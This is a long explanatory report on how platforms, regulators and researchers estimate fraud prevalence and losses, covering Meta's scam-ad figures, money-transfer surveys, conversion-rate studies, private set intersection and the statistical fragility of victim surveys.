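The 25,000-item audit doesn't need the classifier's error rates, because reviewers check directly how many flagged and unflagged items are fraudulent. But reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly marked one legitimate item in 1,000 as fraud, a simple random sample would show a prevalence of about 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Rechecking everything they marked as fraud would catch most of these errors and involve only a few hundred items. Finding the fraud they missed is harder, because it could be anywhere in the rest of the sample.

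### Meta's estimates of scam advertising

According to the Meta documents that Reuters disclosed in November 2025, the company projected late in 2024 that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The 15 billion scam advertisements a day included only the "higher risk" ones, which showed clear signs of fraud and brought in about $7 billion a year. Their prevalence can't be calculated unless Meta also discloses how many advertisements it showed in total.

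Meta's spokesman called the 10.1% figure "rough and overly-inclusive". He said the company had later found a lower number, but declined to give it. In February 2026 another Meta employee, Rima Amin, told a London conference that "real scams" might have accounted for 3–4% of 2024 revenue, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). Amin said the 10.1% figure also covered suspicious advertisements that might not be fraudulent, and legitimate businesses whose advertisements scammers seemed to have copied.

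These statements are less contradictory than they seem. The $16 billion includes illegal gambling and banned medical products as well as scams. The $7 billion for higher-risk scams is about 4.3% of Meta's 2024 revenue, slightly above Amin's range of 3–4%. But Meta hasn't published how it arrived at that range. If its staff applied the written policy as they did to the Singapore examples, they would have left out many advertisements that the police considered scams.

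The threshold for suspicion matters as much as the definition. Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud, and charged higher prices to suspected advertisers below that threshold. The table shows an invented network with $1 billion in revenue that sorts advertisers by the probability of fraud its classifier assigns them.

| Classifier's probability of fraud | Revenue | Share truly from fraud | Revenue from fraud |
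|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | $10 million | 97% | $9.7 million |
| 50% to 95% | $40 million | 70% | $28 million |
| 20% to 50% | $60 million | 30% | $18 million |
| Under 20% | $890 million | 0.5% | $4.5 million |

Fraud accounts for 6% of this network's revenue. The network would report 1% if it counted only the advertisers it was ready to ban, 5% if it counted everyone more likely than not to be fraudulent, and 11% if it counted everyone with at least a 20% probability of being fraudulent. A finance department could reasonably use the 11% to estimate how much revenue a crackdown might threaten, since a crackdown would also hit some legitimate advertisers, but a spokesman could reasonably call that figure too inclusive. The network could avoid the argument by having reviewers check a random sample from each row and publishing separate results for scams, banned goods and undecided cases.

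An overly inclusive measure can still show a trend if its definition stays the same. Meta calculated that banned advertisements of all kinds brought in 19% of its revenue from China before it set up a team to tackle them, and 9% by the end of 2024. After it disbanded the team, the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. All three figures may be too high, but the changes between them suggest that the team helped reduce the share.

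Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, citing the 15 billion daily views and the projection of about 10% of revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Santa Clara County had filed a similar suit in May.

### The prevalence figures that platforms publish

Meta and YouTube have published the results of sampling audits for years, though mostly for content other than fraud. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that nudity and sexual activity received 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content 0.20–0.21%. These figures include views of content that Meta later removed and of content it never detected. Meta's March report gave the number of scam advertisements removed but no estimate of their prevalence, although Meta promised more comprehensive data in future. Meta's estimate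 of fake accounts is more closely related to fraud, but it also includes harmless mistakes, such as a personal profile for a pet.

YouTube's violative view rate is the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. In the first quarter of 2021 it was 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Barnett judged the method statistically sound but didn't see the underlying data or assess the quality of the reviewers' decisions. YouTube acknowledges that the margin of error doesn't cover reviewers' mistakes.

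Google's *Transparency Report* describes the rate as "excluding spam", a category closely tied to scams, so the rate is of little use for measuring fraud. YouTube groups spam, deceptive practices and scams under one heading in its enforcement statistics, and the published method doesn't make clear whether the rate excludes all three. The rate also omits livestreams unless they later become ordinary videos. It can change when the rules change, and YouTube reports that stricter rules on online gambling raised it slightly in 2025.

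Neither company's figures show how unevenly people encounter harmful content. This matters for fraud because, according to the documents Reuters obtained, users who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them. If 0.1% of all views go to scams, most users may see very few while a small group sees many. That group may also be the most likely to lose money, so a platform that multiplies total views by an average conversion rate could badly misestimate the loss.

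### Fraud that no single item reveals

All these methods work only if a reviewer can recognise fraud in the sampled item, but every part of a scam can look innocent. In one case Reuters describes, advertisements on Facebook and Instagram led people to WhatsApp groups, where supposed American investment advisers persuaded them to buy stock at inflated prices. The FBI seized $214 million in proceeds. A reviewer who saw only an advertisement for investment advice might have had no reason to mark it as fraud. Some scammers also use software that makes a fraudulent advertisement look harmless to the platform.

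The same is true of a request to an AI model to translate "Good morning, did you sleep well?" A reviewer may recognize the deception only after seeing that one account is conducting thirty such friendships under different names. For this kind of fraud, the platform should sample accounts or advertisers and let reviewers look at several months of their activity, including linked accounts and the websites they send people to.

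Reviewers have to read many conversations from each account for this to work. If 2% of a scammer's conversations contain an obvious clue, such as a request for a fake transfer receipt, a reviewer who reads 10 random conversations has an 18% chance of seeing one. With 100 conversations, the chance is 87%. Reviewers can save time by searching each sampled account for likely clues first, as long as they also read some accounts in full to learn what the search misses.

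Some accounts will remain ambiguous, and forcing reviewers to choose would hide this. Suppose they examine 10,000 random accounts and find 10 clear scammers and 40 they can't classify. The platform can report that between 0.1% and 0.5% of accounts are fraudulent, leaving aside any scammers who looked entirely legitimate. A year later, it can check whether users, banks or the police have reported any of the 40 uncertain accounts.

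## Following sampled cases to victims and payments

A platform can estimate how many of its accounts are fraudulent by auditing a sample, but the audit doesn't show how much money those accounts took. To find that out, someone has to trace particular cases to the victims and their payments.

Gulf Times describes a case in which scammers took over the Facebook account of a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter and used it to promote cryptocurrency investments. The recruiter thinks Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline. By then a former army officer had lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues had also lost money. A police investigator helped trace C$65,000 of the victims' money to Nigeria. The losses were unusually easy to link to the account because the victims knew its owner. But a journalist chose the case for its story, so C$65,000 is a poor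 guide to the average loss from a hacked account, which has to be estimated from a random sample.

### Asking people why they sent money

Western Union and MoneyGram let a customer pay in cash at one shop for someone else to collect at another, often in a different country. Telephone fraudsters in Canada used both companies heavily in the early 2000s. In 2003, North Carolina and six other states surveyed Western Union customers who had sent money to Canada the year before. The states picked senders at random rather than from complaints, according to the Vermont Attorney General (2013), so the survey could include victims who had never reported anything. The fraud-induced share came from what these senders disclosed about their transfers.

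The states found that more than 29% of transfers above $300, and 58% of the money, resulted from fraud, according to the Washington State Attorney General. The average fraudulent transfer was over $1,500. If 29% of transfers made up 58% of the money, the average fraudulent transfer was about 3.4 times as large as the average legitimate one, so the average legitimate transfer was roughly $440.

Official accounts of the survey disagree about the share of transfers that were fraudulent. The Alaska Attorney General's *Western Union Enters Agreement with Majority of States' Attorneys General* (2005) also gives 29%, but the New York Attorney General's *Western Union Agrees to Help Combat Telemarketing Fraud* (2005) gives 38%, and an FTC proposal in the Federal Register (2013) rounds the figure to one-third. The New York account doesn't mention the $300 threshold, but that is unlikely to explain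 the gap, because smaller transfers were probably less often fraudulent and including them should have lowered the share. All of these accounts give 58% as the fraudulent share of the money, which is also the more useful figure for estimating losses.

The measured share of fraud depends heavily on the minimum transfer size. The Vermont comment describes the 29% as "artificially" low because the sample included transfers as small as $300. It would be fairer to call it the share for transfers above $300; the share among larger transfers is probably higher. In 2008 the FTC surveyed people who had used MoneyGram to send at least $1,000 to Canada during four months of 2007. Fraud had induced at least 79% of those transfers, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2009) against the company. Because the thresholds differ, the gap between 29% and 79% doesn't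 show that MoneyGram had more fraud than Western Union.

Neither the states' announcements nor the FTC's complaint gives the number of people who took part or the share who refused. Refusals could change the result considerably. Suppose investigators contact 1,000 senders, 600 answer, and 240 of those describe a fraud. That is 40% of the people who answered, but the share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the other 400 were victims, to 64%, if all of them were. Some victims may have been too ashamed to answer, and others may not have reported a fraud because they were still expecting their lottery winnings. People sending money to relatives may also have been reluctant to discuss it with a government office.

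MoneyGram's records offer a rough check on the survey's 79%. In 2008, the company received five or more fraud complaints about large transfers to each of 131 Canadian agents, the shops that paid out the cash. These were about a tenth of the agents that received large transfers from the United States, but they handled $93.7 million of the $118.0 million sent, or 79.4%. If nearly every large transfer to those agents was fraudulent and hardly any to other agents were, the fraudulent share of the money would be close to the survey's figure. The close match is partly luck, because the survey's figure is a share of transfers in 2007 and the 79.4% is a share of money in 2008. Even a corrupt agent probably had some honest customers. Still, given these records, the survey is unlikely to have been wildly wrong.

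The size of transfers supports the same conclusion. In 2006, transfers to agents with at least five complaints averaged $1,705, compared with about $440 for agents with none.

The FTC also compared some of MoneyGram's records with a government register. In fraud complaints about Ontario agents, it found 2,655 driver's licence numbers that agents had recorded when paying out money. The province had never issued 2,610 of them. This confirms that the people collecting the money used false identities, but it doesn't give the share of all transfers that were fraudulent. To estimate that share, investigators could run the same check on a random sample of transfers, including those nobody complained about, without depending on victims to answer the phone.

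Surveying senders revealed much more fraud than complaints did. According to the FTC, MoneyGram received more than 20,600 fraud complaints, and the agency put losses between 2004 and 2009 at over $84 million. If fraud accounted for 79% of the money in large transfers to Canada in 2008, victims lost about $93 million that year alone.

Money transfer companies already have a record of the payment and the sender's details, so they only need to ask why the customer paid. A messaging service or an advertising network would have to ask whether the person paid, which requires a much larger sample. Suppose an advertising network writes to 20,000 people who clicked on scam advertisements, and a quarter of them answer. If one in 200 of those who answer lost money, the network would find 25 victims, enough to estimate the conversion rate to within about 40% either way. The average loss would be even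 less certain. If 24 of the victims lost £1,000 each and one lost £200,000, the average would be almost £9,000, but it would have been £1,000 if that one victim hadn't answered.

The network should also wait several months before asking, or it will miss people whom scammers are still persuading. An AI developer usually can't run such a survey, because it rarely knows how to reach the people its users write to.

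### Measuring how many people pay

Researchers have measured conversion rates for a few kinds of online crime by finding places where they could see both the message and the response. The best-known example is *Spamalytics* (2008), by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, which studied Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam and passed its instructions through intermediate machines. The researchers ran some of those machines and changed the instructions so that links in the emails led to their own copy of an online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a basket, but the site stopped them at the checkout and took no payment details.

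In 26 days, Storm sent about 348 million of these emails. They led to 10,522 visits to the pharmacy's site and 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million emails. About 0.27% of visitors tried to buy something. Two other campaigns invited people to download a program, which the researchers had replaced with a harmless one, and about 8% of visitors ran it. The conversion rate evidently depends on what the message asks people to do.

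Even 348 million emails gave an imprecise result, because precision depends on the number of purchases and there were only 28. The 95% range for the expected number is about 19 to 40. The researchers also couldn't tell whether all 28 people would have completed their payment. Some spam pharmacies really did send pills, so not every sale is a fraud in the ordinary sense.

A company that criminals impersonate can sometimes link visits to a scam page with later fraud. Many phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords, load logos and other files from the genuine site, so the company's logs record a request each time someone opens one. In *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020), Oest, Zhang and colleagues used these records to follow phishing attacks for a year, and counted 4.8 million victims visiting the pages. They then checked visitors' accounts for later fraud and found that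 at least 7.42% of visitors gave away their login details and then suffered a fraudulent transaction. This method misses phishing pages that use their own copies of every file, and those pages may belong to more careful criminals.

A small group of highly successful campaigns accounted for 89% of the victims. An estimate based on a random sample of campaigns can therefore badly misstate the total loss. If 1% of campaigns did most of the damage, a sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of including none of them, and the estimate would be far too low. The sample would also have a 26% chance of including two or more, which would make the estimate about double the true loss or higher. A platform can reduce this risk by following all of its largest fraudulent accounts or campaigns and sampling only from the rest.

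When victims pay in cryptocurrency, researchers can observe the payments as well. In a giveaway scam, someone posing as a celebrity or a company promises to send back double whatever people pay in. In *Give and Take*, Liu, Kappos and colleagues (2024) collected posts on Twitter and livestreams on YouTube and Twitch that promoted these scams. They followed the links to the scammers' websites, copied the wallet addresses there, and looked up payments to those addresses on public blockchains. About one in 1,000 scam tweets produced a victim, as did four in 100,000 livestream views. The scammers took nearly $4.62 million from a few hundred people, an average of more than $4,600 each.

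Any address the researchers didn't find would make this total too low. Scammers can also pay into their own wallets to make a giveaway look popular, which would make the total too high unless the researchers recognised those payments. The method works because giveaway scammers publish their addresses. In romance baiting, the scammer gives the address to the victim in a private conversation, so an outsider can't collect it. An AI developer could collect it if the scammer pastes that conversation into its chatbot.

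The rates look very different partly because the researchers divided by different things:

| Type of attack | Denominator | People who paid, tried to pay or lost money |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spam | Emails sent | 1 in 12.4 million |
| Pharmacy spam | Emails that mail servers accepted (estimated) | 1 in 3 million |
| Pharmacy spam | Visits to the website | 1 in 376 |
| Giveaway scam | Scam tweets | 1 in 1,000 |
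| Giveaway scam | Livestream views | 1 in 25,000 |
| Phishing | Visitors to the page | At least 1 in 13 |

The pharmacy's 28 purchases give a rate per visit that is 33,000 times the rate per email sent. A platform has to choose a rate whose denominator matches what it has counted. An advertising network that counts views, for example, could not use the rate per tweet, since one tweet may have many thousands of views.

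A victim rate from one kind of scam may not apply to another, even if the denominators match. Meta's estimated 15 billion daily views of scam advertisements would produce 600,000 victims a day at the rate for giveaway livestreams, but about 1,200 at the rate for pharmacy emails. Neither rate comes from advertisements on Meta, and there is no good reason to prefer either. Meta would get a better estimate by following a few thousand of its own users.

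### Starting from the victim

Starting with victims who have already reported fraud to their bank and tracing it back to its source takes much less work than following a platform's cases forward to victims. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator got its figures on technology platforms this way, using banks' records of where victims believed each scam had started. These records include actual losses, which a platform's own audit can't provide.

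The regulator's 54% figure for Meta in 2023 is a share of cases, not of money as Gulf Times reports. If it were a share of money, Meta would account for £184 million of the £341 million lost. At Meta's average of about £525 per case, that would require some 350,000 cases, more than British banks recorded from all sources combined.

The regulator's data omit victims who never reported the scam to their bank, and include only the platform each victim named. Banks could improve the data by asking victims for the scammer's username, phone number or advertisement, and letting the platform search its own records for it.

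The platform could check only a sample of cases. Suppose a bank has 2,000 cases, and victims named the platform in 1,000 of them and another source in the rest. The platform checks a sample of 100 cases from each group and finds that the scammer used its service in 90 of the first hundred and 15 of the second. It can then estimate that it was involved in 900 + 150 = 1,050 cases. The victims' answers gave nearly the same total only because the roughly 100 cases they wrongly attributed to the platform offset most of the roughly 150 they missed. These errors might not offset each other for another platform, or when the bank adds up money instead of cases.

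Once the platform has found these accounts, it can also see how many other people they contacted. A conversion rate calculated from these accounts alone would be too high, because each has at least one victim. Suppose 100 fraudulent accounts each contact 1,000 people. Ten of the accounts defraud one person each and the other 90 defraud nobody, so one in 10,000 of the people contacted loses money. Tracing back from the ten victims would find only the ten accounts that defrauded them. Those accounts contacted 10,000 people, so the rate would appear to be one in 1,000. To get the conversion rate right, the platform has to start from a random sample of fraudulent accounts, search for victims of each, and keep the accounts with no victims in the calculation.

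### Matching lists without revealing them

To search for victims in this way, a platform needs to compare the people its fraudulent accounts contacted with the people who reported fraud to a bank. Neither company can just hand over its list, because the bank's would reveal who had been defrauded and the platform's would reveal who had talked to suspected criminals. Scrambling the phone numbers doesn't solve this if both companies use the same rule. There are few enough phone numbers that either company could scramble every possible number and look for matches on the other's list.

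Private set intersection is a family of cryptographic methods that let two organisations find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. The version most useful for measuring fraud reveals only how many entries match. A common way to do this relies on the fact that powers can be applied in either order. For example, cubing a number and then raising the result to the fifth power gives the same answer as raising it to the fifth power first and then cubing.

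Suppose fraudulent accounts on a platform contacted Ana, Ben and Cara, and a bank's fraud file lists Ben, Cara and Dev. Both companies use the same public rule to turn each person's phone number into a code. The platform secretly chooses the power 3, and the bank secretly chooses 5. After each calculation, they divide by 23 and keep only the remainder, which makes the steps hard to reverse when the numbers are large.

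1. The platform cubes its three codes and sends the results to the bank.
2. The bank raises those results to the fifth power, shuffles them and sends them back.
3. The bank also raises its own three codes to the fifth power, shuffles them and sends them to the platform.
4. The platform cubes the bank's numbers and compares the two lists.

| Person | Code | Platform's power only | Bank's power only | Both powers |
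|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 21 | | 14 |
| Ben | 6 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Cara | 13 | 12 | 4 | 18 |
| Dev | 10 | | 19 | 5 |

At the end, the platform has the numbers 14, 8 and 18 from its own list and 5, 8 and 18 from the bank's. Both lists contain 8 and 18, so two of the people its fraudulent accounts contacted are in the bank's fraud file. The platform can't tell which two, because the bank shuffled the numbers before returning them. Anyone could break this example by trying every possible power, so real systems use numbers far too large for that.

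The method can be extended to measure the total amount victims lost. The bank attaches each victim's loss in an encrypted form that the platform can add up but not read. If Ben lost £400 and Cara lost £5,600, the platform adds their encrypted losses and the bank decrypts only the sum, £6,000. *On Deploying Secure Computing* (Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google uses this technique to measure how much people spend after seeing an advertisement. An advertising network could measure losses to scam advertisements in nearly the same way, using a bank's fraud file in place of a shop's sales records.

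Finding a platform's user in a bank's fraud file doesn't prove that the platform had anything to do with the loss. If 70% of the bank's customers used a messaging service, and the service compared all its users with the file, it would match about 70% of victims even if no scammer had used it. The service should submit only the people whom fraudulent accounts contacted. Some of them will still have lost money to somebody else, so the service can also submit a group of similar users whom those accounts did not contact. If 300 of 100,000 contacted people appear in the fraud file, compared with 120 of 100,000 similar people, about 180 of the 300 probably lost money because of the contact. This works only if the two groups are otherwise equally likely to fall for a scam, which may not be true because scammers choose their targets carefully.

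The two companies also have to agree on a minimum list size, because a platform that submitted only one name would learn whether that person was a victim. They will miss people who gave each company a different phone number or who bank elsewhere.

AI developers have fewer identifiers to match. They seldom know a target's phone number, but their logs may contain the bank accounts or wallet addresses where a scammer told victims to send money. A developer could compare those with banks' lists of accounts that received stolen money. This would find only the losses from scammers who pasted in payment instructions.

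### The failure to agree on sharing data

The main obstacle is getting companies to take part. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) describes a failed American attempt. The FTC and CTIA, a wireless industry trade association, led a project on scam text messages within an advisory group that the FTC had set up under a 2022 law. Its members planned to explore how telecoms companies, financial firms and public agencies could share more data, including known phishing campaigns and the messages that phone users report as spam by forwarding them to 7726.

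The members met several times but reached no consensus. Representatives of the two industries disagreed about what data, if any, they could share on text messages that impersonate banks, and about whether companies could share data systematically or only with one other company at a time. They agreed that the talks had been helpful and that they would continue to cooperate informally. Another of the committee's projects, led by a telecoms association, a banking association and Western Union, completed an inventory of existing data-sharing schemes.

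These talks were about stopping scam texts, which banks and phone companies both want to do. They may find it harder to agree on measuring losses, because a phone company that helped calculate its share could give banks an argument for making it pay. Private set intersection would protect customers' identities but still reveal the total, which may be what the company most wants to keep private.

A public agency with access to both sets of records can match them without the companies' agreement. Devesh Raval, an economist at the FTC, matched consumers named in nine of the agency's enforcement cases to complaints about the same companies. To measure losses, a regulator could require a platform to supply a random sample of fraudulent accounts and banks to search for payments to the people behind them.

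## Victim surveys

Victim surveys need no data from platforms or banks, but a few hundred victims, at most, usually have to stand for millions.

If *n* people answer on behalf of a population of *N*, each answer counts for *N*/*n* people, and

estimated national loss = (*N* / *n*) × total loss reported by respondents

Statisticians give more weight to people from groups that the sample underrepresents. In a survey of 10,000 people representing 260 million adults, the average weight is 26,000. At that weight, a respondent who lost $200 adds $5.2 million to the national total, and one who claims to have lost $500,000 adds $13 billion.

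### Three official surveys

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) added questions about fraud to its regular crime survey in late 2017. About 51,200 adults answered, each representing almost 4,800 people. Morgan (2021), in *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*, estimated that 1.25% of adults, or 3.0 million people, had lost money to fraud in the previous 12 months. The mean loss was $1,090, the median was $200, and the total was $3.2 billion. The margin of error was about ±9% for the number of victims but ±33% for the total loss, giving a range of $2.2 billion to $4.3 billion before allowing for mistaken answers.

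The number of victims also depends on the definition. Morgan counted people who didn't get their money back. Counting everyone who said yes to an initial screening question would raise the number to 3.9 million. The strictest definition would lower it to 1.9 million. For some frauds, that definition required victims to have tried to recover the money and found they had no chance of getting it back.

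The FTC's survey of mass-market fraud for the same year found that 15.9% of adults, or about 40 million people, were victims, according to *FTC Releases Results of 2017 Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Survey*, a notice from ICPEN, an international network of consumer protection agencies. That is almost 13 times BJS's figure, and even BJS's loosest definition gives only 1.6%. The two agencies defined fraud differently and used different methods. BJS also asked its questions at the end of an interview about crime, so people may have left out bad purchases that they didn't think of as crimes.

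The median loss in the FTC's survey was $100. Multiplying that by 40 million victims gives $4 billion, but this would be the total loss only if the mean were also $100. In BJS's survey the mean was more than five times the median. With the same ratio, the FTC's total would be about $22 billion.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales is more recent. Interviewers visit people aged 16 and over at home and ask about the previous 12 months. In October 2026 the Office for National Statistics estimated that there were 4.5 million fraud incidents in the year to June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier. Of these, 2.8 million were bank and credit account fraud, such as a criminal using someone's card details. BJS measures that kind of crime in a separate survey of identity theft, so the remaining 1.7 million incidents are closer to what BJS calls fraud.

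The British count also includes incidents in which nobody lost money. In the year to March 2025, about 3 million of 4.2 million incidents involved a loss, and victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those, according to the Office for National Statistics. Its bulletin groups losses into bands instead of giving a total. About 70% of losses were under £250, and 1% were £10,000 or more. That 1% is about 30,000 incidents, worth at least £300 million. The 2.1 million losses under £250 total at most £525 million, so the large losses would exceed them if they averaged £18,000.

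| | FTC | BJS | Crime Survey for England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest period | 2017 | 2017 | Year to June 2026 |
| What it counts | Victims of mass-market fraud | Victims who lost money and didn't get it back | Incidents, including card fraud and cases without a loss |
| Result | 40 million | 3.0 million | 4.5 million |
| Losses | Median $100 | Median $200, mean $1,090, total $3.2 billion | 70% under £250, 1% at £10,000 or more (year to March 2025) |

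Both American surveys predate ChatGPT by five years, so they can't show how AI has changed fraud. The Bureau of Justice Statistics had released no later fraud data by early 2026, according to its *Supplemental Fraud Survey (SFS)* page.

### Why the totals are fragile

The best-known critique of these estimates comes from two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. They argue that a representative sample of people is not a representative sample of losses, because a few victims lose most of the money. They model this with a Pareto distribution, a curve often used for wealth, in which the top fraction *P* of people hold a share

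*W* = *P*^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

of the total. The number α is lower when the money is more concentrated, and is about 2.32 for American wealth. Suppose 2% of the 1,000 people in a survey are victims, and their losses are as concentrated as wealth. The survey has 20 victims, and the formula gives the top 5% of them, which is one person, 48% of the money. Almost half of the national estimate would depend on one answer.

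BJS's larger survey reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Its mean loss was 5.45 times the median. If its losses follow the same kind of curve, the top 1% of victims lost about 64% of the money. The sample contained roughly 640 victims, so about six of them would account for most of the $3.2 billion estimate.

A survey can give a bad estimate even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose one American adult in 100,000 loses $500,000 to fraud each year. Together, these 2,600 people lose $1.3 billion. A survey of 10,000 adults has a 90% chance of including none of them and missing the whole amount. If it includes one, that person's loss adds $13 billion to the national estimate, ten times the true amount.

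Mistakes and lies add to the error, and Florêncio and Herley explain that they tend to push the total up because a reported loss can't be less than zero but has no upper limit. A victim who forgets a $500 loss takes $500 out of the sample's total. One who lost $500 but reports $50,000 adds $49,500, and 99 other victims would have to forget their $500 losses to cancel that out.

"Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys" compares fraud surveys with sex surveys, in which men report three to nine times as many opposite-sex partners as women do. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the two averages must be equal. Most of the gap comes from a few men who claim very large numbers, and it nearly disappears among the 90% of people who report fewer than 20 partners. Fraud surveys have no such cross-check, so similar exaggeration could go unnoticed.

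Single answers have had large effects in official surveys too. In 1983, one wrongly recorded answer added $1 trillion, or 10%, to an estimate of American household wealth. In the FTC's 2006 survey of identity theft, staff rejected two answers that would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion. One was a claim of $999,999 for stolen intellectual property. The FTC estimated identity theft losses at $47 billion in 2004 and $54 billion in 2008, and it seems unlikely that actual losses fell by two-thirds by 2006 and then more than tripled.

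The rarity of fraud also pushes the total up, because false reports from the many non-victims can outnumber the victims the survey misses. Most of the items a classifier flags can be legitimate for the same reason. Suppose 100 of 10,000 respondents are victims. If 10% of the victims don't mention the fraud, the survey misses 10 of them. If 1% of the other 9,900 respondents wrongly claim to be victims, it wrongly adds 99. The survey then counts 189 victims, nearly double the true number. With the same error rates and 5,000 true victims, it would count 4,550, which is slightly too low.

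Victims may also be more willing than other people to take part in a survey about fraud. When victims are rare,

estimated victim rate ≈ true victim rate × (victims' response rate / non-victims' response rate)

so if half of victims answer and only a tenth of non-victims do, the estimate is about five times too high. Florêncio and Herley suspect this happened in a 2007 survey by the research company Gartner, whose rate of phishing victims was ten times what other methods had found.

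They conclude that nobody should trust any existing estimate of cybercrime losses. That seems too harsh for a survey like BJS's, which had a large sample, asked detailed follow-up questions and published its median and margins of error. But the critique still applies to estimates of the frauds that cost victims most. BJS's estimate of 36,010 investment fraud victims came from ten or fewer respondents, too few for Morgan to publish their losses. Yet in complaints to the FTC, older Americans reported losing far more to investment scams in 2024 than to any other kind of fraud.

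### Making a total more reliable

The cheapest way to improve a victim survey is to ask people what happened. For the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the research company Westat interviewed 25 people who had said yes to questions about fraud. Cantor, Giambo and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Questions to Measure Cybercrimes on Three Supplements*, report that one interviewee had lent money to a friend who never paid it back. Another had clicked on an advertisement for pet treats and never received any, but hadn't paid anything. Cantor and colleagues recommend collecting a short summary of the latest incident, which would let staff remove cases like these.

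The survey should also ask for facts that victims know, such as how much they paid, on what dates, and how much they got back. In the FTC's 2006 survey, victims' median estimate of how much the thief had obtained was $500, but the median amount they said they had lost themselves was $0.

Interviewers can check a large reported loss by reading the amount back and asking to see a bank statement. They should also check some small and zero losses, because checking only the largest answers removes exaggerations but leaves in understatements, which makes the total too low.

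Capping answers limits how much a claim that nobody can check can inflate the total. With a cap of $50,000, the $500,000 claim adds $1.3 billion to the national total instead of $13 billion. But a cap also undercounts genuine losses. The 2,600 people in the earlier example lost $1.3 billion, and a capped survey would on average count only $130 million of it. BJS capped its largest answers to protect respondents' privacy, and Morgan notes that the true total is therefore probably higher. A survey could publish its total both with and without the cap, so readers can see how much depends on a few answers.

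Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring any estimate published without a median or another measure of concentration. A median barely moves when one respondent exaggerates, but it can't be turned into a total. A margin of error applies to the total, though it may be too narrow if the sample contains none of the largest losses.

Another recommendation is to sample more heavily from the people who account for most of the total being estimated. The Federal Reserve's survey of household wealth added 438 households from two very wealthy groups to a general sample of 3,824. A fraud survey can't do the same because nobody has a list of everyone with a large loss. A statistician could instead use bank records for losses above, say, £10,000 and a survey for smaller ones. The total would still leave out large losses that victims never reported to a bank.

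### Memory, shame and fraud that victims never notice

People often misremember when something happened. If respondents include frauds from the three months before a 12-month period, an error called telescoping, the survey in effect covers 15 months and its total is about 25% too high. BJS's main crime survey corrects for telescoping, partly by interviewing the same households repeatedly and removing incidents they have already reported, but BJS did not correct the 2017 fraud results for it. Respondents also forget some frauds, probably most often those with small losses, which makes the total too low.

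Shame also lowers the count. In a British survey for the year to March 2025, victims mentioned shame, embarrassment or self-blame in 13% of the fraud incidents they described to interviewers. Those who felt these most strongly may not have mentioned the fraud at all. People can answer the survey's questions about domestic abuse and sexual victimisation privately, because many don't disclose these to an interviewer, but interviewers ask about fraud aloud. Private questions might find more victims of romance scams, although interviewers would then have less chance to clear up misunderstandings.

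People can't report fraud they don't know about, however the questions are worded. A donor to a fake charity may never find out. If the victim of an investment scam finds out after 18 months, the payments may fall outside the period the survey covers. The British survey also leaves out people in care homes, and the American one leaves out people in institutions.

### Random samples and opt-in panels

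BJS uses a probability sample, which gives every household on its list a known chance of selection. Many companies instead use opt-in panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys. These panels are much cheaper, but they can produce very different results.

Westat recruited its interviewees from a panel of about 25 million members. It asked 11,014 of them BJS's screening questions on fraud, and 36.1% said yes to at least one, compared with 1.6% in BJS's own survey. For investment fraud, the figures were 11% and 0.03%. Taken literally, the panel's result would mean 88 million American victims. The period covered may explain part of the gap, because Westat's later interviews asked whether people had *ever* experienced each fraud, while BJS asked about a 12-month period. But Cantor and colleagues found that many people on the panel had counted telemarketing, spam and other annoyances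 as fraud.

Weighting the panel to match the country's mix of ages and sexes wouldn't correct for people who say yes too readily, since they can be of any age or sex. Researchers can measure the problem by asking about a fraud that doesn't exist. If 8% of respondents say they lost money to it, a result of 11% for investment fraud means very little.

Even in a probability sample, some people refuse to take part. BJS's response rate was 57.6% after refusals at every stage, though Morgan found no evidence that this biased the results.

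### What a survey can say about one platform

Dividing victims by platform makes a small sample smaller. In 2017 BJS asked only victims of relationship fraud how contact began. This category includes romance scams and scams by people posing as relatives. BJS estimated that 26,350 of these victims had met the fraudster on social media, based on five or six respondents. The 95% confidence interval runs from a few hundred to more than 52,000.

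A larger survey would help, but it would be expensive. Suppose 1% of adults are victims and 15% of those met the scammer on a particular network. A survey of 10,000 people would find about 15 such victims, enough to estimate the total number in the population to within about ±50%. Getting to within ±20% would require surveying about 64,000 people. Estimating the money they lost that precisely would require many more.

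The British survey asks about first contact for every kind of fraud. In the year to March 2025, victims reported no contact with the offender in 79% of incidents. Of the rest, 39% began with a phone call and 32% online, so online contact started about 7% of all incidents. This figure probably understates the role of advertising networks, because a person who clicks on an advertisement and pays a fake shop could truthfully report no contact. Victims reported none in 68% of consumer and retail frauds.

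Most victims can say where a fraud began if the question is clear. When Westat tested the question "How did you first find out about the money or prize?" and similar wording for other frauds, about 30 of 40 answers fitted the categories offered. Some people struggled because the fraud had several stages, such as an email with a link to a website. A few instead described how they discovered it was a scam. Others couldn't easily tell social media from websites. People gave both WhatsApp and ChatGPT as examples of a "chat application", so a victim who chose that category could mean either a chatbot or the app where they met the scammer.

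Cantor and colleagues suggest putting "first" in capitals and recording only the first contact, which keeps the question simple. That would not be enough to estimate a platform's involved loss. If a scammer sends a text message and then moves the victim to WhatsApp, the survey would count only the text message. A more useful set of questions would be:

1. Where did you FIRST see the offer or hear from this person? Please name the app, website or company.
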